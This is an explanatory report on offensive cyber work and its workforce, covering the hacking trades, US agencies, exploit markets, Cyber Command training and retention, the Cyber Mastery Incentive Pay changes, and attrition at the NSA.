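# Offensive cyber talent in government agencies and private exploit markets

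## The kinds of hacking work and who employs hackers

Offensive cyber work means breaking into computer systems, or building the tools that other people use to break in. Governments do it to collect intelligence and support military operations. Companies do it with permission, attacking their own systems or a client's to find weak points before somebody else does. Few people can do this work against well-defended targets. They work for intelligence agencies, military commands, defence contractors, dealers in hacking tools, security-testing firms, software companies and, more recently, AI labs. Outsiders call them all hackers, but they practise several different trades.

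### One operation, start to finish

Suppose an intelligence agency wants to read the email of an office that buys parts for another country's missile programme. The office keeps its software up to date and its staff do not open strange attachments. Target analysts begin by learning what equipment and software the office uses.

To get into a system, the agency then needs a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that lets someone make the system do what its owner does not allow. People who look for these flaws are called vulnerability researchers. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), which draws on interviews with about thirty people in and around the trade, describes the search as slow manual work. Researchers read through a product's code, which may run to millions of lines, looking for small mistakes. Some already used AI to help with the reading.

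Most of the work comes after a vulnerability is discovered. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Its developer, often the researcher who found the flaw, has to determine whether the flaw is useful, whether the exploit works every time, whether it might alert the target, and whether it works on more than one version of the product. A single exploit seldom achieves much on a modern system, so the developer links several into an exploit chain. Testing makes the result more reliable, but it also gives the manufacturer more time to find and fix the flaw. As long as the manufacturer does not know about the flaw, both the flaw and its exploit are called zero-days. DeSombre Bernsen estimates that the whole job takes six to eighteen months of full-time work for a widely used product.

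Many real operations skip all this. A deceptive email or an "n-day" is often enough. An n-day is an exploit for a publicly known flaw, and it still works on anyone who has not installed the update. The imaginary office installs its updates, so the agency has to take the expensive route.

The exploit gets the agency's code running on one machine. Another developer has written the program that will stay there and the command-and-control system, the servers and accounts the agency uses to send instructions and get data back. An operator then conducts the intrusion from a keyboard. The US military calls this job Interactive On-Net Operator, or ION. The operator might have to get from one machine in an unfamiliar network to the mail server without setting off an alarm. The Department of Defense's *Cyberspace Operator* role description includes network navigation, forensic analysis and reconnaissance.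 An exploitation analyst studies the target network and advises the operator on where to go next. According to *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, officials at US Cyber Command regard three jobs as critical: the operator, the exploitation analyst and the "capabilities developer" who builds the tools.

The mail itself goes to an all-source analyst, who compares it with other intelligence and may not know how to hack anything.

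*A Primer on the Proliferation of Offensive Cyber Capabilities* (DeSombre, Campobasso and colleagues, 2021) divides the work along similar lines but adds management and training as capabilities in their own right. Its example is Stuxnet, the malware that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear site and that investigators attribute to the United States and Israel. According to the paper, Stuxnet contained five zero-day exploits, and its developers kept updating it and tailored it to the specific industrial hardware at Natanz. That tailoring required someone who understood centrifuge controllers, in addition to general hacking talent.

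### Why one specialist cannot stand in for another

A good web tester knows how sites check logins and handle user input, but may never have had a reason to learn how a phone's operating system manages memory or how to get past the several layers of protection designed to stop such attacks. Writing a phone exploit requires both. An exploit writer may have spent ten years on one product in a laboratory without ever working inside a live network, where the target's administrators are watching and mistakes are hard to undo.

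DeSombre Bernsen found that some companies in the exploit trade could make one part of an exploit chain but had to buy the others from middlemen. Some government customers can use a bare exploit themselves, while others lack the staff to do that and need a finished product.

In June 2026 Katherine Sutton, the assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, said the US military was also moving from a "generalist model" towards separate career tracks, MeriTalk's *Sutton* reported. The tracks include industrial control systems, cloud infrastructure, AI and firmware (the software built into a device's hardware).

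People move between these trades. Hacking contests and bug bounties (rewards that companies pay to outsiders who report flaws in their products) teach skills that government hacking also needs, and offensive firms recruit from both. But the move takes time. Founders of research firms complained to DeSombre Bernsen of a "training valley of death", the year or more that a new graduate needs before producing anything the firm can sell. Advanced operator training in the military can also last a year or more, and GAO puts its cost in the hundreds of thousands of dollars.

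Much of what people learn in that time is tacit skill, which nobody can fully write down and which comes from doing the work, usually next to someone better at it. One example is sensing that something on a network is wrong and that it is time to leave. Certificates and CVs are therefore fairly weak evidence of ability, and the best judge of a specialist is often another person in the same specialism.

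### The employers

The National Security Agency (NSA) has two main missions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). One is signals intelligence, the collection of other people's communications and data, and the other is protecting the government's own national security systems. *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in September that the agency planned a reorganisation with five mission centres and expected to start in October.

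US Cyber Command is a military body that defends the Department of Defense's networks, supports commanders in the field and conducts attacks when ordered to. Its founding commander, Keith Alexander, traces it to October 2008, when a five-person team found 1,500 pieces of Russian malware on a classified military system. Alexander says in Broadband Breakfast's *Four NSA Directors Address American Offensive Cyber Power* (2026) that the secretary of defense called soon afterwards and asked for a command that would combine intelligence and military authority.

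Those authorities come from different parts of US law. Title 50 governs intelligence, including covert action, for which the president must sign a written finding and notify the intelligence committees of Congress. Title 10 governs the armed forces, and Congress has declared that clandestine military operations in cyberspace are traditional military activities, which need no such finding. The two kinds of operation can be hard to tell apart, because spying on a network and disabling it can begin with the same intrusion. *A New Framework for Cyber Operations* (2024) calls the divide between the two titles obsolete for modern cyber operations.

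One general, currently Joshua Rudd, runs both NSA and Cyber Command. The Senate confirmed him in March 2026 (Reuters, *US Senate confirms National Security Agency director, ending long vacancy*). The reason for sharing a leader is mostly practical. Cyber Command moved in with NSA at Fort Meade, Maryland, in 2010 so that it could use the agency's people, infrastructure and expertise. According to MeriTalk's *Rudd Vows Review of NSA-CYBERCOM Tie*, the overlap was supposed to be temporary, but Congress has barred a split until the command has the systems and tools to operate alone. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) also cites a 2022 study in favour of keeping a single leader. The public account of the study's conclusion comes from Timothy Haugh, who was not a neutral party because he had held both posts.

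Government agencies can buy from contractors. Large firms such as RTX (formerly Raytheon), L3Harris and Peraton compete for the main contracts and often subcontract part of the technical work to small research companies, which attract people who want high pay and flexible hours. The government may pay for extra researchers to work alongside its own team, or for a year's access to everything a firm discovers. Customers with less expertise can buy complete spyware, of which Pegasus, made by the Israeli company NSO Group, is the best-known example.

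Exploit brokers buy exploits from researchers and resell them, mostly to governments. Brokers stay in business because researchers without government contacts have great difficulty finding buyers themselves. An exploit may pass through several brokers, each adding a mark-up, and the agency that finally buys it often doesn't know who made it.

Testing firms attack systems with the owner's permission. A penetration test looks for weaknesses within an agreed scope, and a red team goes further by imitating a real attacker. Testers may use the same techniques as an intelligence agency, but the stakes are lower. If a tester trips an alarm, the client learns that its detection works, whereas an agency operator who trips one may lose both the operation and the exploit.

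Software companies also employ vulnerability researchers, so that they can fix the flaws those researchers find. DeSombre Bernsen notes that defensive employers hire many hackers and former government engineers who might otherwise have built offensive tools. AI laboratories now hire from the same small pool of people. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were partners in a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for AI systems that find and repair software flaws. Laboratories also need people who can test how well their own models can carry out attacks.

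China has the same kinds of hacking work but organizes it differently. Its Ministry of State Security does vulnerability research itself, and DeSombre Bernsen says the government contracts out whole operations, while American agencies mostly buy tools.

A security clearance, which is government permission to see classified information, limits who can move between these employers. Many US exploit contracts are classified, so a firm needs cleared staff and an approved facility before it can bid. Foreigners generally cannot hold a US clearance. Interviewees told DeSombre Bernsen that foreigners and small firms end up supplying such contracts anyway, through middlemen, and that the government pays extra for it. An accountant and an operator may hold the same clearance, so it doesn't indicate skill. Clearances also make hiring from this field harder, because people who have spent their careers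 on classified work usually cannot show the best of it.

### What the workforce figures count

Official figures are plentiful but nearly useless for estimating how many people have advanced offensive skill. GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025) counted about 61,000 military and civilian personnel, plus more than 9,500 contractors, in almost 440 defence organisations that conduct cyberspace operations. That total includes attackers, defenders and the people who keep the department's networks running. The Department of Defense's *Cyber Workforce Framework* is broader still. It has 74 work roles, and a list from CAE Community shows privacy compliance managers, legal advisers and programme auditors among them.

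Narrower counts help only a little, because they don't show how many people could conduct a difficult intrusion. Cyber Command's operational arm, the Cyber Mission Force, reached full capacity in 2018 with over 6,200 people in 133 teams, but some of those teams only defend, and others provide planning and analysis. The Cyber National Mission Force, which is part of it, has about 2,000 people, according to ExecutiveGov's *Matthew Lennox Takes Command of Cyber National Mission Force*.

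GAO found in 2022 that the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps tracked staffing by career field rather than work role, so they could not tell whether they were short of operators in particular. All three had begun tracking work roles by April 2025. According to slides from a 2023 AFCEA conference, the vacancy rate was 24% across the broad IT management job series but much higher in some specialist roles, such as target network analyst.

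Figures from outside government have the same weakness. HackerOne, a bug bounty platform, reported around 600,000 users in 2020. Security experts who spoke to DeSombre Bernsen thought that perhaps thousands of people worldwide could find zero-day vulnerabilities and write exploits for them, and that only some low hundreds could learn to do it well. The estimate comes from a few insiders, some of whom sell this skill and benefit from its reputation for scarcity. It also covers only researchers, not operators. But even if it is too low by a factor of ten, the bounty platforms have hundreds of registered users for every expert.

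Similarly, only 21 of the 461 university centres of excellence in cybersecurity that the NSA recognises are certified to teach cyber operations.

### Judging a machine

These distinctions matter more now that AI models can do some of the work. Nadya Bliss, a co-author of the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), said in ASU News' *AI is a cybersecurity problem — and also a solution* (2026) that a sophisticated attack used to require a fairly sophisticated attacker. If a model can supply that skill, governments and companies need to know how skilled the model is. According to a survey of experts by the Institute for Security and Technology, which Cybersecurity Dive covered, a government without its own benchmarks has to take claims about AI capability on faith.

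Some tests of how well an AI model hacks can be scored without an expert. A capture-the-flag (CTF) task, for example, is a hacking puzzle that the player solves by retrieving a hidden string, so a computer can mark the answer. But a retrieved string does not show whether an exploit would be dependable enough to use in the field, whether a real defender would have noticed the intrusion, or how long a skilled person would have needed for the same job. Judging these things takes people who have done the same kind of hacking, since a web tester is poorly placed to grade a phone exploit. Many of the best-qualified people work under secrecy rules, for employers with their own uses for them. This section describes who can make these judgments and where they work.

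## How Cyber Command trains military operators and tries to keep them

The US military trains its own operators, which takes years. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps recruit, pay and promote them, but they work for Cyber Command. Each service has had its own rules on who may train as an operator, how long they must stay afterwards and how much extra they earn. This arrangement causes much of Cyber Command's trouble keeping people.

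### From recruit to operator

A recruit goes through basic training and then learns a career field, such as the Army's cyber operations specialist, known as 17C. Cyber Command assigns people by work role, which the career field doesn't determine. Army officials told GAO that they look for the "best athlete", meaning that they give more weight to a person's skills than to the career field. The Army and Air Force send both enlisted personnel and officers to train as Interactive On-Net Operators (IONs), while the Navy and Marine Corps allow only enlisted personnel.

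Cyber Command wants more say in who joins it, and it is developing an aptitude test. Lieutenant General William Hartman, then its acting commander, told senators in January 2026 that recruiting stations should give the test to young hackers who want to serve and offer high scorers a contract to become operators. According to the hearing transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Department's Cyber Force Generation Plan* (2026), the command also plans to test people already serving in other specialties, much as the Army looks for Delta Force candidates.

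The services teach the basics, and Cyber Command supervises the training for each work role. An Air Force officer, for example, spends six to nine months on undergraduate cyber warfare training and may then go straight into ION training, reaching certification after about three years in total. Enlisted airmen may work in an Air Force cyber unit for three years before ION training. ION training and certification alone take between one and nearly three years. Some of that time is spent waiting, as Army officials described long breaks between courses and delays between nominating someone and getting them into a classroom.

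The services' own courses may also duplicate one another. GAO recommended that the department look into merging similar courses, and the department agreed. Of the about 61,000 people in GAO's 2025 count, 14,542 were aligned with Cyber Command, across 81 organisations. The rest worked for the individual services or other defence bodies.

Once qualified, operators take part in a series of operations and move up from basic level to "journeyman" (called "senior" in the pay rules) and then master. In time they supervise the next group of trainees. Hartman admitted to the senators that the command had not produced many masters because training and certification had taken too long. According to NDTV's *Team Trump Faces Backlash After US Hackers Face $1,000 Monthly Pay Cut*, a syndicated Bloomberg story, the command has about two dozen master operators in a core force of more than 6,000, and training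 one can take several years and cost over $1.5 million.

The account from Bloomberg's anonymous sources fits what Hartman said in public. They also said that basic operators rarely contribute directly to missions, which is slightly at odds with Hartman's description of newly qualified people going on to conduct operations. Both could be true if beginners mostly assist.

### What the services get back

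In a December 2022 study, GAO examined how much service the military gets from people after this training. Its auditors spent fifteen months reading each service's policies, interviewing officials and analysing staffing data for fiscal years 2017 to 2021. Officials from the Army, Air Force and Marine Corps estimated that ION training cost between $220,000 and $500,000 per person, excluding travel. GAO could not check these estimates independently because the price changes with the training contract and the number of students.

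At the time, the Navy and the Air Force required anyone who completed the training to serve three years of active duty. Officials in both services considered that enough for about one assignment. The Marine Corps had no such rule, and Marines who started training as soon as they could had about 13 months left to serve when they finished.

The Army had general rules that based required service on the length of training, and GAO calculated that an ION graduate might owe about 1.9 years as an officer or 2.4 years as an enlisted soldier. But the Army's regulations didn't list the ION courses, so career counsellors lacked the information to work out what anybody owed. Some officers left the military soon after certification.

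Dividing the cost of training by the years of service that follow shows how much these rules matter.

| Service after training | Cost per year if training costs $220,000 | Cost per year if training costs $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 months | $203,000 | $462,000 |
| 3 years | $73,000 | $167,000 |
| 6 years | $37,000 | $83,000 |

Training an operator who leaves at the end of a three-year obligation costs the service $73,000 to $167,000 per year of work. If the operator stays another three years, that yearly cost halves. The benefit of keeping operators is probably greater than this saving, since they improve with practice and experienced operators help train beginners.

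To keep cyber personnel longer, the services spent at least $160 million a year on retention bonuses between 2017 and 2021. The number of Army cyber operations specialists who took bonuses fell from 100 in 2017 to 72 in 2021, while the average bonus rose from $29,000 to about $49,000.

Army officials defended the expense by comparing the $92,000 bonus they offered an ION-certified soldier over six years with the roughly $400,000 they estimated it would cost to replace that soldier. On those figures, the bonus pays for itself if about one in four recipients would otherwise have left. The services mostly judged their bonuses by whether they met staffing targets, which doesn't show how many recipients would have left without one. GAO recommended in 2017 that the department measure whether it was using special pay efficiently, but the department still had not done so five years later.

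The staffing targets were not much help in identifying shortages either. GAO treated a career field as short of people if fewer than 80% of its authorised positions were filled. By that measure, four of the six Marine Corps fields were short in 2021, while most fields in the other services were not. The Army, for instance, had filled 98% of its 17C positions. But 17C soldiers do eight different jobs at Cyber Command, and officials there told GAO that three of the eight, all of high value to the command, were critically understaffed, which the Army's figures for the whole career field did not show.

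GAO has since marked all six of the study's recommendations as implemented. The Marine Corps set a service obligation for ION training in January 2023. The Army revised its regulation for officers that August and set obligations for enlisted soldiers through a temporary memo while it rewrote their regulation. The other three recommendations concerned the tracking of work roles, which the Marines now do outside their main personnel system. So the services have a better idea of which work roles are short of people, and they have a clearer claim on people who have just finished the course, though those people can still choose to leave when their obligation ends.

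### Why people leave after the first tour

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, accepts much of the blame for losing cyber operators. CYBERCOM 2.0, announced in November 2025, is its plan to change how it recruits, trains and keeps its cyber forces. The plan's public summary describes a typical case in which an operator spends three years in a critical cyber job, then has to move to an unrelated one, where their skills fade. A private company offers them much more money to keep hacking. The department says many operators chose to leave.

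The Department of War's *CYBERCOM 2.0 Attributes*, a set of slides on the plan, likewise says top talent "often" leaves after a first tour for lack of career progression and incentives. The slides give no departure rate, so it is hard to judge how common this is or how much rotation and money each contribute. The account is still plausible, because it fits what Army officials told GAO and the department had little reason to invent something unflattering to itself.

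The remedy is mostly to keep operators in the same line of work for longer. An operator might do an extended tour on one of Cyber Command's national teams, move to a cyber unit in their own service and later return to train others. Teams would alternate between missions and periods of training and recovery to reduce burnout. The plan also includes a new training centre that will find or commission specialised courses, many from companies and universities.

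At the January hearing, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand called the plan "tinkering". She pointed out that the training centre would not be fully operational until the third quarter of fiscal year 2031, and that Cyber Command had held authority over much of this since a 2017 law. Hartman replied that the command had the authority but could not enforce anything because it did not get control of the money until 2024. Assistant Secretary Katherine Sutton, who oversees the plan, said that the longer timetable was for reaching the whole force and that the centre was not meant to be a building.

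Hartman's answer explains the slow start fairly well but is less reassuring about what happens next, because the services still recruit and manage these people and, as Gillibrand said, guard that control closely. Sutton said she looked forward to the "internal battles".

Some operators continue the work after leaving active duty. Members of the Delaware and Maryland Air National Guard serve part-time in the Cyber National Mission Force, and Hartman said they bring deep expertise from their civilian jobs. He also said that the small companies Cyber Command wants to hire to build its tools often employ former members of its own teams. The government recovers some of its investment in training this way, though it has to pay again for the skills.

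### Cyber Mastery Incentive Pay

Each service used to decide what to pay its operators on top of their salary. According to U.S. Army Cyber Command's *FACT SHEET* (2024), the Army's Cyber Assignment Incentive Pay ranged from $200 to $1,500 a month, depending on assignment, certification and skill level. GAO found in 2022 that the Army paid $1,000 to $1,500 a month for critical roles such as ION, while the Navy paid its IONs $150 to $300. A soldier could therefore receive over $1,000 a month more than a sailor doing the same job.

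In June 2026 the Pentagon announced a single system, Cyber Mastery Incentive Pay (C-MIP), to start on 1 October. It has two parts, and a person can receive both. Skill pay depends on whether someone is at the basic, senior or master level. Special duty pay goes to people in jobs that Cyber Command considers exceptionally demanding, such as instructors.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon announces ‘Cyber Mastery Incentive Pay’* (2026) noted that the announcement gave no amounts. Joshua Stiefel, a former staff member of the House Armed Services Committee, told DefenseScoop that the programme was long overdue and that the fiscal 2027 budget request for cyber incentive pay was $103 million. The services sometimes use such money to cover other personnel costs, so it may not reach operators.

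Sutton said officials had done in 60 days what normally takes years. The services then received their instructions about three weeks before the launch. Lawrence (2026), in *The Pentagon’s new cyber mastery incentive model promised a ‘new era.’*, reported from internal documents that some troops would lose between $100 and $1,000 a month. The Army expected to be hit hardest because it had paid the most before. The Air Force, which had started its own incentive programme only in 2025, was still working out what to do. The Navy generally expected raises.

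The largest cuts fell on people at basic level. In late September Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, emailed other leaders advice on what to tell a soldier whose incentive pay was about to fall from $1,000 a month to nothing. He suggested saying that the soldier could volunteer for extra duties to earn more, and mentioning financial assistance programmes. A thousand dollars a month was an ordinary amount for someone at basic level in a critical role. In the Army Board for Correction of Military Records' *Record of Proceedings* (2025), a soldier claims that rate as a basic-level exploitation analyst. Basic-level developers stood to lose $850 a month, according to Military Times' *‘Nobody’s losing pay’* (2026).

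The Pentagon backed off in a memo dated 1 October, the day the programme began, which allowed the services to keep their old incentive pay for a year. People who qualify for C-MIP now receive the old or new amount, whichever is higher, until 30 September 2027 (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP ‘transition plan’*). Everyone else stays on the old pay. To qualify for C-MIP, people must belong to the Cyber Mission Force or its supporting headquarters and work as an operator, exploitation analyst, capabilities developer, host analyst or network analyst.

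Eubank told an Army conference on 12 October that "nobody's losing pay", which is true for the coming year. After that, the Pentagon intends to pay people strictly by their level and special duties, although it has said it will review the transition before it ends. The services must submit revised pay plans by 1 January 2027.

How much masters gain is less clear. Bloomberg, citing Army documents, reported raises of up to $3,500 a month, while Military Times reported $100 to $250 a month. The smaller figure may cover only skill pay and the larger one may add special duty pay, since a person can draw both, but no official has confirmed this. When reporters asked about the effects on troops, the Pentagon and the services would not say how many people would gain or lose, and some spokespeople cited operational security. An extra $42,000 a year might make a master operator reconsider leaving,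 but $3,000 or less probably would not.

### Should pay follow mastery?

There is a good case for C-MIP. Master operators oversee Cyber Command's most sensitive missions, and if it really has only about two dozen of them, losing even three or four would hurt. The old Army system also gave analysts little reason to improve. An analyst could get $1,000 a month at basic level and no more than $1,500 at any level, so years of further training added at most $500 a month. C-MIP increases the reward for advancing, and it is meant to pay people in different services the same for the same work.

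Master operators start as beginners, so cutting beginners' pay risks losing future masters. Matt Pearl, who worked on emerging technologies at the White House under President Biden, told Bloomberg that officials were not thinking about the talent pipeline "in a holistic way". A rough calculation supports his criticism. Taking $12,000 a year from 33 basic-level operators saves just under $400,000, about what the Army says it costs to replace one ION. If the cut causes even one more of the 33 to leave each year, the replacement cost cancels the saving, and the military also loses that person's skills.

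Beginners also can't control how fast they advance, because they depend on places in courses and on a certification process that Hartman called too slow. It seems harsh to cut their pay for having to wait. Volunteering for extra duties may not help much either, since Bloomberg described a workforce already under heavy pressure from the war with Iran and other conflicts, and grieving for several colleagues who died by suicide over the summer.

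AI may make the early years harder still. Sutton (2026), in *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton Assistant Secretary of War for Cyber Policy*, told a House committee that AI would automate some lower-risk activities and free people for specialised work. That is sensible for people who already have the specialised skills, but those who don't may need the lower-risk work to learn them.

The Pentagon told Lawrence that more than 21% of the Cyber Mission Force had earned higher qualifications since June and would get raises. This is its best evidence that people are responding. The share is large for four months, given that the process has been widely considered slow. Without a breakdown, outsiders can't tell whether people became more skilled, certification got faster, or units caught up on old paperwork.

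Even raises of $3,500 a month for two dozen master operators would cost only about $1 million a year, or 1% of the $103 million request. Raises for master-level analysts and developers would add to that, but there can't be very many of them if the command has produced as few masters as Hartman suggested. The Pentagon could therefore pay masters more and leave basic-level pay unchanged, which is in effect what it is doing during the transition year. It has until October 2027 to decide whether to continue.

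### Would a separate Cyber Force keep more people?

Some members of Congress and outside experts want to go further and create a Cyber Force, a separate military service alongside the Army, Navy and others. This could help keep people. A single service could set one pay scale without negotiating with several others, which Stiefel said takes a lot of work. It would also have less reason to move a good operator into an unrelated job after three years, because its main work would be hacking and network defence.

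Gillibrand wants to add an academy. At the January hearing, she argued that the military will never match private salaries, which she put at $400,000 or $600,000 for the people it most wants, but can offer a free degree in return for service. Sutton agreed that this works. The government paid for her master's degree in exchange for a period of service, and she was still there more than 20 years later. Hartman also liked the idea of a joint academy, which wouldn't require creating a new military branch.

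He was against separating cyber forces from the existing services, at least for now. He said he needs people who understand air defences to plan an operation against an enemy's, and the Air Force supplies them. He also wanted improvements by 2027 and thought CYBERCOM 2.0 was more likely to deliver them than a separate force. Cristina Stassis of Military Times reported that setting up a Cyber Force would take at least a year and $10 billion, which is more than sixty times what the services were spending each year on cyber retention bonuses at the time of GAO's review.

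Sutton argued that the department needs better careers, training and pay whatever Congress decides. She is probably right about retention. A new service could end the rotations and the unequal pay, but CYBERCOM 2.0 is already supposed to do both. The strongest reason for a Cyber Force is doubt that the existing services will cooperate. A new service would still have to give people the same long training and then persuade them to turn down the same job offers.

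## Why civilian specialists leave the National Security Agency

The NSA's civilian hackers don't face the routine transfers to unrelated jobs that Cyber Command's operators do, and some stay for decades. Those who leave may want better pay, or may have reached retirement age or accepted a government offer to go early. Others become frustrated with their leaders or their hours. The agency publishes almost nothing about which of these reasons matters most. Much of the evidence comes from former employees talking anonymously to reporters, and people with a grievance are probably more likely to talk.

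### How many leave

Agency officials supplied the most specific attrition rates for *NSA is losing talent over low pay, flagging morale and reorganization* (2018), a Washington Post story syndicated in The Virginia Gazette. Lieutenant General Hartman, acting head of both the NSA and Cyber Command for most of 2025, gave a House subcommittee newer figures, which appear in AFCEA's *U.S. Cyber Command and NSA Positioned To Persevere Personnel Cuts*. *NSA to host a hacker reunion in bid to rebuild secretive unit* (Matishak, 2026) gives a total for all of 2025.

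| Period | Group | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2010s | Science, technology and maths staff | 5.6% a year |
| Late 2010s | Hackers and staff of the round-the-clock watch centre | 8% to 9% a year |
| A normal year, according to Hartman | Whole agency, retirements | About 7% a year |
| 2025 cuts, according to Hartman | Whole agency | 8% in 90 days |
| All of 2025, according to Matishak | Whole agency | About 2,100 people, or 8% |

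These figures count different things, so they don't form a trend. Hartman's 7% would mean that the retirement rate alone now exceeds the rate at which technical staff once left for all reasons. Technical staff may have been younger than the rest of the agency, or Hartman may have been speaking loosely about departures of every kind. But 2025 was clearly unusual. An agency that loses 7% a year loses about 1.7% in 90 days, so an 8% cut in that time is between four and five times the normal pace.

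The departures also took longer than Hartman's 90 days suggests. According to Nextgov/FCW's *NSA has met 2,000-person workforce reduction goal, people familiar say* (2025), the agency reached its target only towards the end of the year. Many employees had accepted deferred resignation, agreeing to leave early but drawing a salary for a set period, so they could remain on the payroll for months after agreeing to go.

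Small differences in the older rates add up over time. If 5.6% of a group leaves every year, half of it is gone after about 12 years. At 8.5%, the midpoint for hackers and watch-centre staff, half is gone after about eight years.

An agency-wide total can hide a serious loss. If 20 of the 40 people who understand a certain kind of foreign telephone equipment quit, the team loses half its staff, but the agency loses less than 0.1% of the roughly 26,000 people that Matishak's figures imply. Something like this seems to have happened in the late 2010s, when a former official said some groups had lost almost half their staff. The agency was filling its vacancies, so the headcount looked healthy, but a senior intelligence official said most of the new people lacked the experience of those they replaced.

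The agency's elite hacking unit, Tailored Access Operations (TAO), has higher turnover than the rest of the NSA because of its pace of work. A former official told Matishak that "low dozens" of people left the unit in 2025. TAO had over 2,000 people about a decade ago. If it is still that size, 36 departures, for example, would be under 2%, which is suspiciously low for a unit with high turnover. At the old rate of 8% to 9%, 160 to 180 people would leave in a normal year. The official may have counted only people who left because of the cuts, or the unit may have shrunk.

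Outsiders can't settle this because the NSA classifies the size of its hacking unit. It also classifies the size of its total workforce, to prevent foreign governments from working out how the United States divides its spying effort. A figure for the hacking unit would help them more than the total would.

### Pay and its ceiling

US defence intelligence agencies pay most civilians by grade and by step within the grade. They also add a supplement to base pay, which can be larger for skills that are hard to hire. Under the Defense Civilian Intelligence Personnel System's 2026 table (DCIPS, 2026), certified operators and exploitation analysts get an extra 80% at grade 11, 70% at grades 12 and 13, and 65% at grades 14 and 15. Ordinary federal employees get between 17% and 46%, depending on where they work, according to the Office of Personnel Management's *January 2026 Pay Schedules* (2026).

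| Grade | Certified cyber role, step 1 | Certified cyber role, step 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | $114,831 | $156,946 |
| 12 | $129,987 | $177,653 |
| 13 | $154,573 | $197,200 |
| 14 | $177,286 | $197,200 |
| 15 | $197,200 | $197,200 |

The DCIPS table doesn't name the NSA, but the agency's *Benefits That Fit Your Life* mentions a specialised pay scale for technical careers, and a job advertisement for network staff (NSA, 2026) used the same grades and $197,200 maximum as the table.

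That ceiling is the salary for level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for senior political appointees (OPM, *Salary Table No. 2026-EX*, 2026). It limits base pay plus the supplement, but not bonuses. Someone at grade 14 reaches it at step 5, and promotion to grade 15 then adds nothing to their salary. If the steps in grade 14 kept rising at the same rate, the last would pay about $242,000, which is about $45,000 a year more than the ceiling allows. The supplement therefore helps most in the early and middle grades, while the ceiling limits pay for the experienced people who are hardest to replace.

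The National Security Act lets the NSA's director set higher pay for certain cyber positions, up to level II of the Executive Schedule ($228,000 in 2026), and even higher pay for named individuals with advanced skills. The number of hackers who benefit is not public.

The best evidence that people leave for money comes from exit interviews. OODA Loop's *In Fierce Battle for Cyber Talent, Even NSA Struggles to Keep Elites* (2015) quotes an NSA personnel official who said departing staff wrote that they were "leaving to double my salary", even though Congress had given the agency more freedom to pay retention bonuses. Twice the current pay ceiling is about $394,000, close to the lower of the two private salaries that Senator Gillibrand cited. Exit interviews may overstate the role of money, because it is easier to tell an employer about a better offer than about a bad manager. But by 2018,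 fairly junior people in industry could earn more than the NSA's top officials.

Pay is also a problem for junior staff. According to a former official cited by VOA in 2017, the agency had too little money for promotions, and some younger employees needed second jobs to live near Washington. Another former employee complained in 2018 that pay and promotion favoured seniority over skill.

### Retirement and the 2025 exit offers

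Many specialists leave for reasons unrelated to any grievance, such as retirement. The NSA hired heavily in the 1980s, and officials attributed part of the losses of the late 2010s to that generation retiring. Dave Luber, who led the agency's Cybersecurity Directorate and had once run TAO's Remote Operations Center, retired in May 2025 after 38 years. He left during the cuts, but The Record's *NSA cyber director Luber to retire at month's end* noted that he retired normally, without taking the government's exit offer.

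In February 2025, the NSA began offering deferred resignation to eligible employees, as a spokesperson confirmed to NPR (NPR's *Trump offers deferred resignation to national security and intelligence workers* (2025)). The Trump administration then told the agency to cut 8% of its civilians. According to The Record's *NSA to cut up to 2,000 civilian roles*, the agency avoided mass firings by focusing the cuts on senior people near the end of their careers, so that it could keep recent hires. One source repeated a rumour that about 100 senior executives were leaving.

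Hartman told the subcommittee that everyone who left did so voluntarily and that most were eligible to retire. Nextgov/FCW's sources later said that the agency had terminated some employees. Hartman spoke before the agency had finished cutting staff, so the two accounts don't necessarily conflict.

Paying people near retirement to leave is one of the less harmful ways to shrink the NSA, because some would have left within a year or two anyway. But the skills described earlier pass from one person to another, and a hacker who retires at 57 instead of 62 might have trained several younger ones in those five years.

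Nextgov/FCW's *A leadership vacuum and staff cuts threaten NSA morale, operational strength* (2025) reported that some people who left the agency found a saturated job market and discovered that the skills they had developed at Fort Meade did not match what industry wanted. High private salaries probably explain the loss of people with scarce, transferable skills much better than they explain the 2025 exits as a whole.

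### Eleven months without a permanent director

In April 2025 the administration fired General Timothy Haugh, the director, after the far-right activist Laura Loomer recommended it. It also removed Haugh's civilian deputy, Wendy Noble, and the agency's top lawyer, April Falcon Doss. Hartman became acting director. The White House blocked one candidate for the permanent job and dropped a plan to nominate Hartman. The agency had no permanent director until Rudd was confirmed in March 2026.

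Other leaders left in the meantime, including Luber's deputy, his directorate's chief operating officer, and Morgan Adamski, a 17-year NSA veteran who was the top civilian at Cyber Command. Nextgov/FCW's *Cyber Command executive director departs for expected role in private sector* quoted her as wanting to "live and learn from the other side" and perhaps bring that knowledge back to government one day.

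Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argued that the firings would hurt recruitment and retention because people join the NSA to protect the country, not a political party. That is plausible, and a person familiar with the agency told Nextgov/FCW that morale had been low for months. Another said that, because of turnover at the top, middle managers lacked the backing to try anything new. These accounts describe morale but don't show that anyone resigned because of Haugh's firing. The exit offers, a government shutdown that sent some staff home and the loss of leaders all came in the same year, so their effects are very hard to separate.

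### Two reorganisations

The evidence that bad management drives hackers away is stronger for the 2010s. In 2016 Admiral Michael Rogers, then the director, began a reorganisation called NSA21, which combined the spying and network-defence sides of the agency. Tailored Access Operations (TAO), the agency's elite hacking unit, lost its name and its standing as a separate office. *NSA revives 'Tailored Access Operations' name for elite hacking unit* (Matishak, 2026) quotes a former employee who said the agency had been bringing developers and operators closer together until NSA21 split them apart. Others complained that the changes pushed their missions aside.

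At a meeting of the hacking division that year, someone brought up the number of departures with Rogers. According to several people familiar with the exchange, he denied that attrition had increased and told his staff to stop complaining and get back to work. An agency spokesman did not dispute this account and said that staff concerns had since led to higher pay and more promotions.

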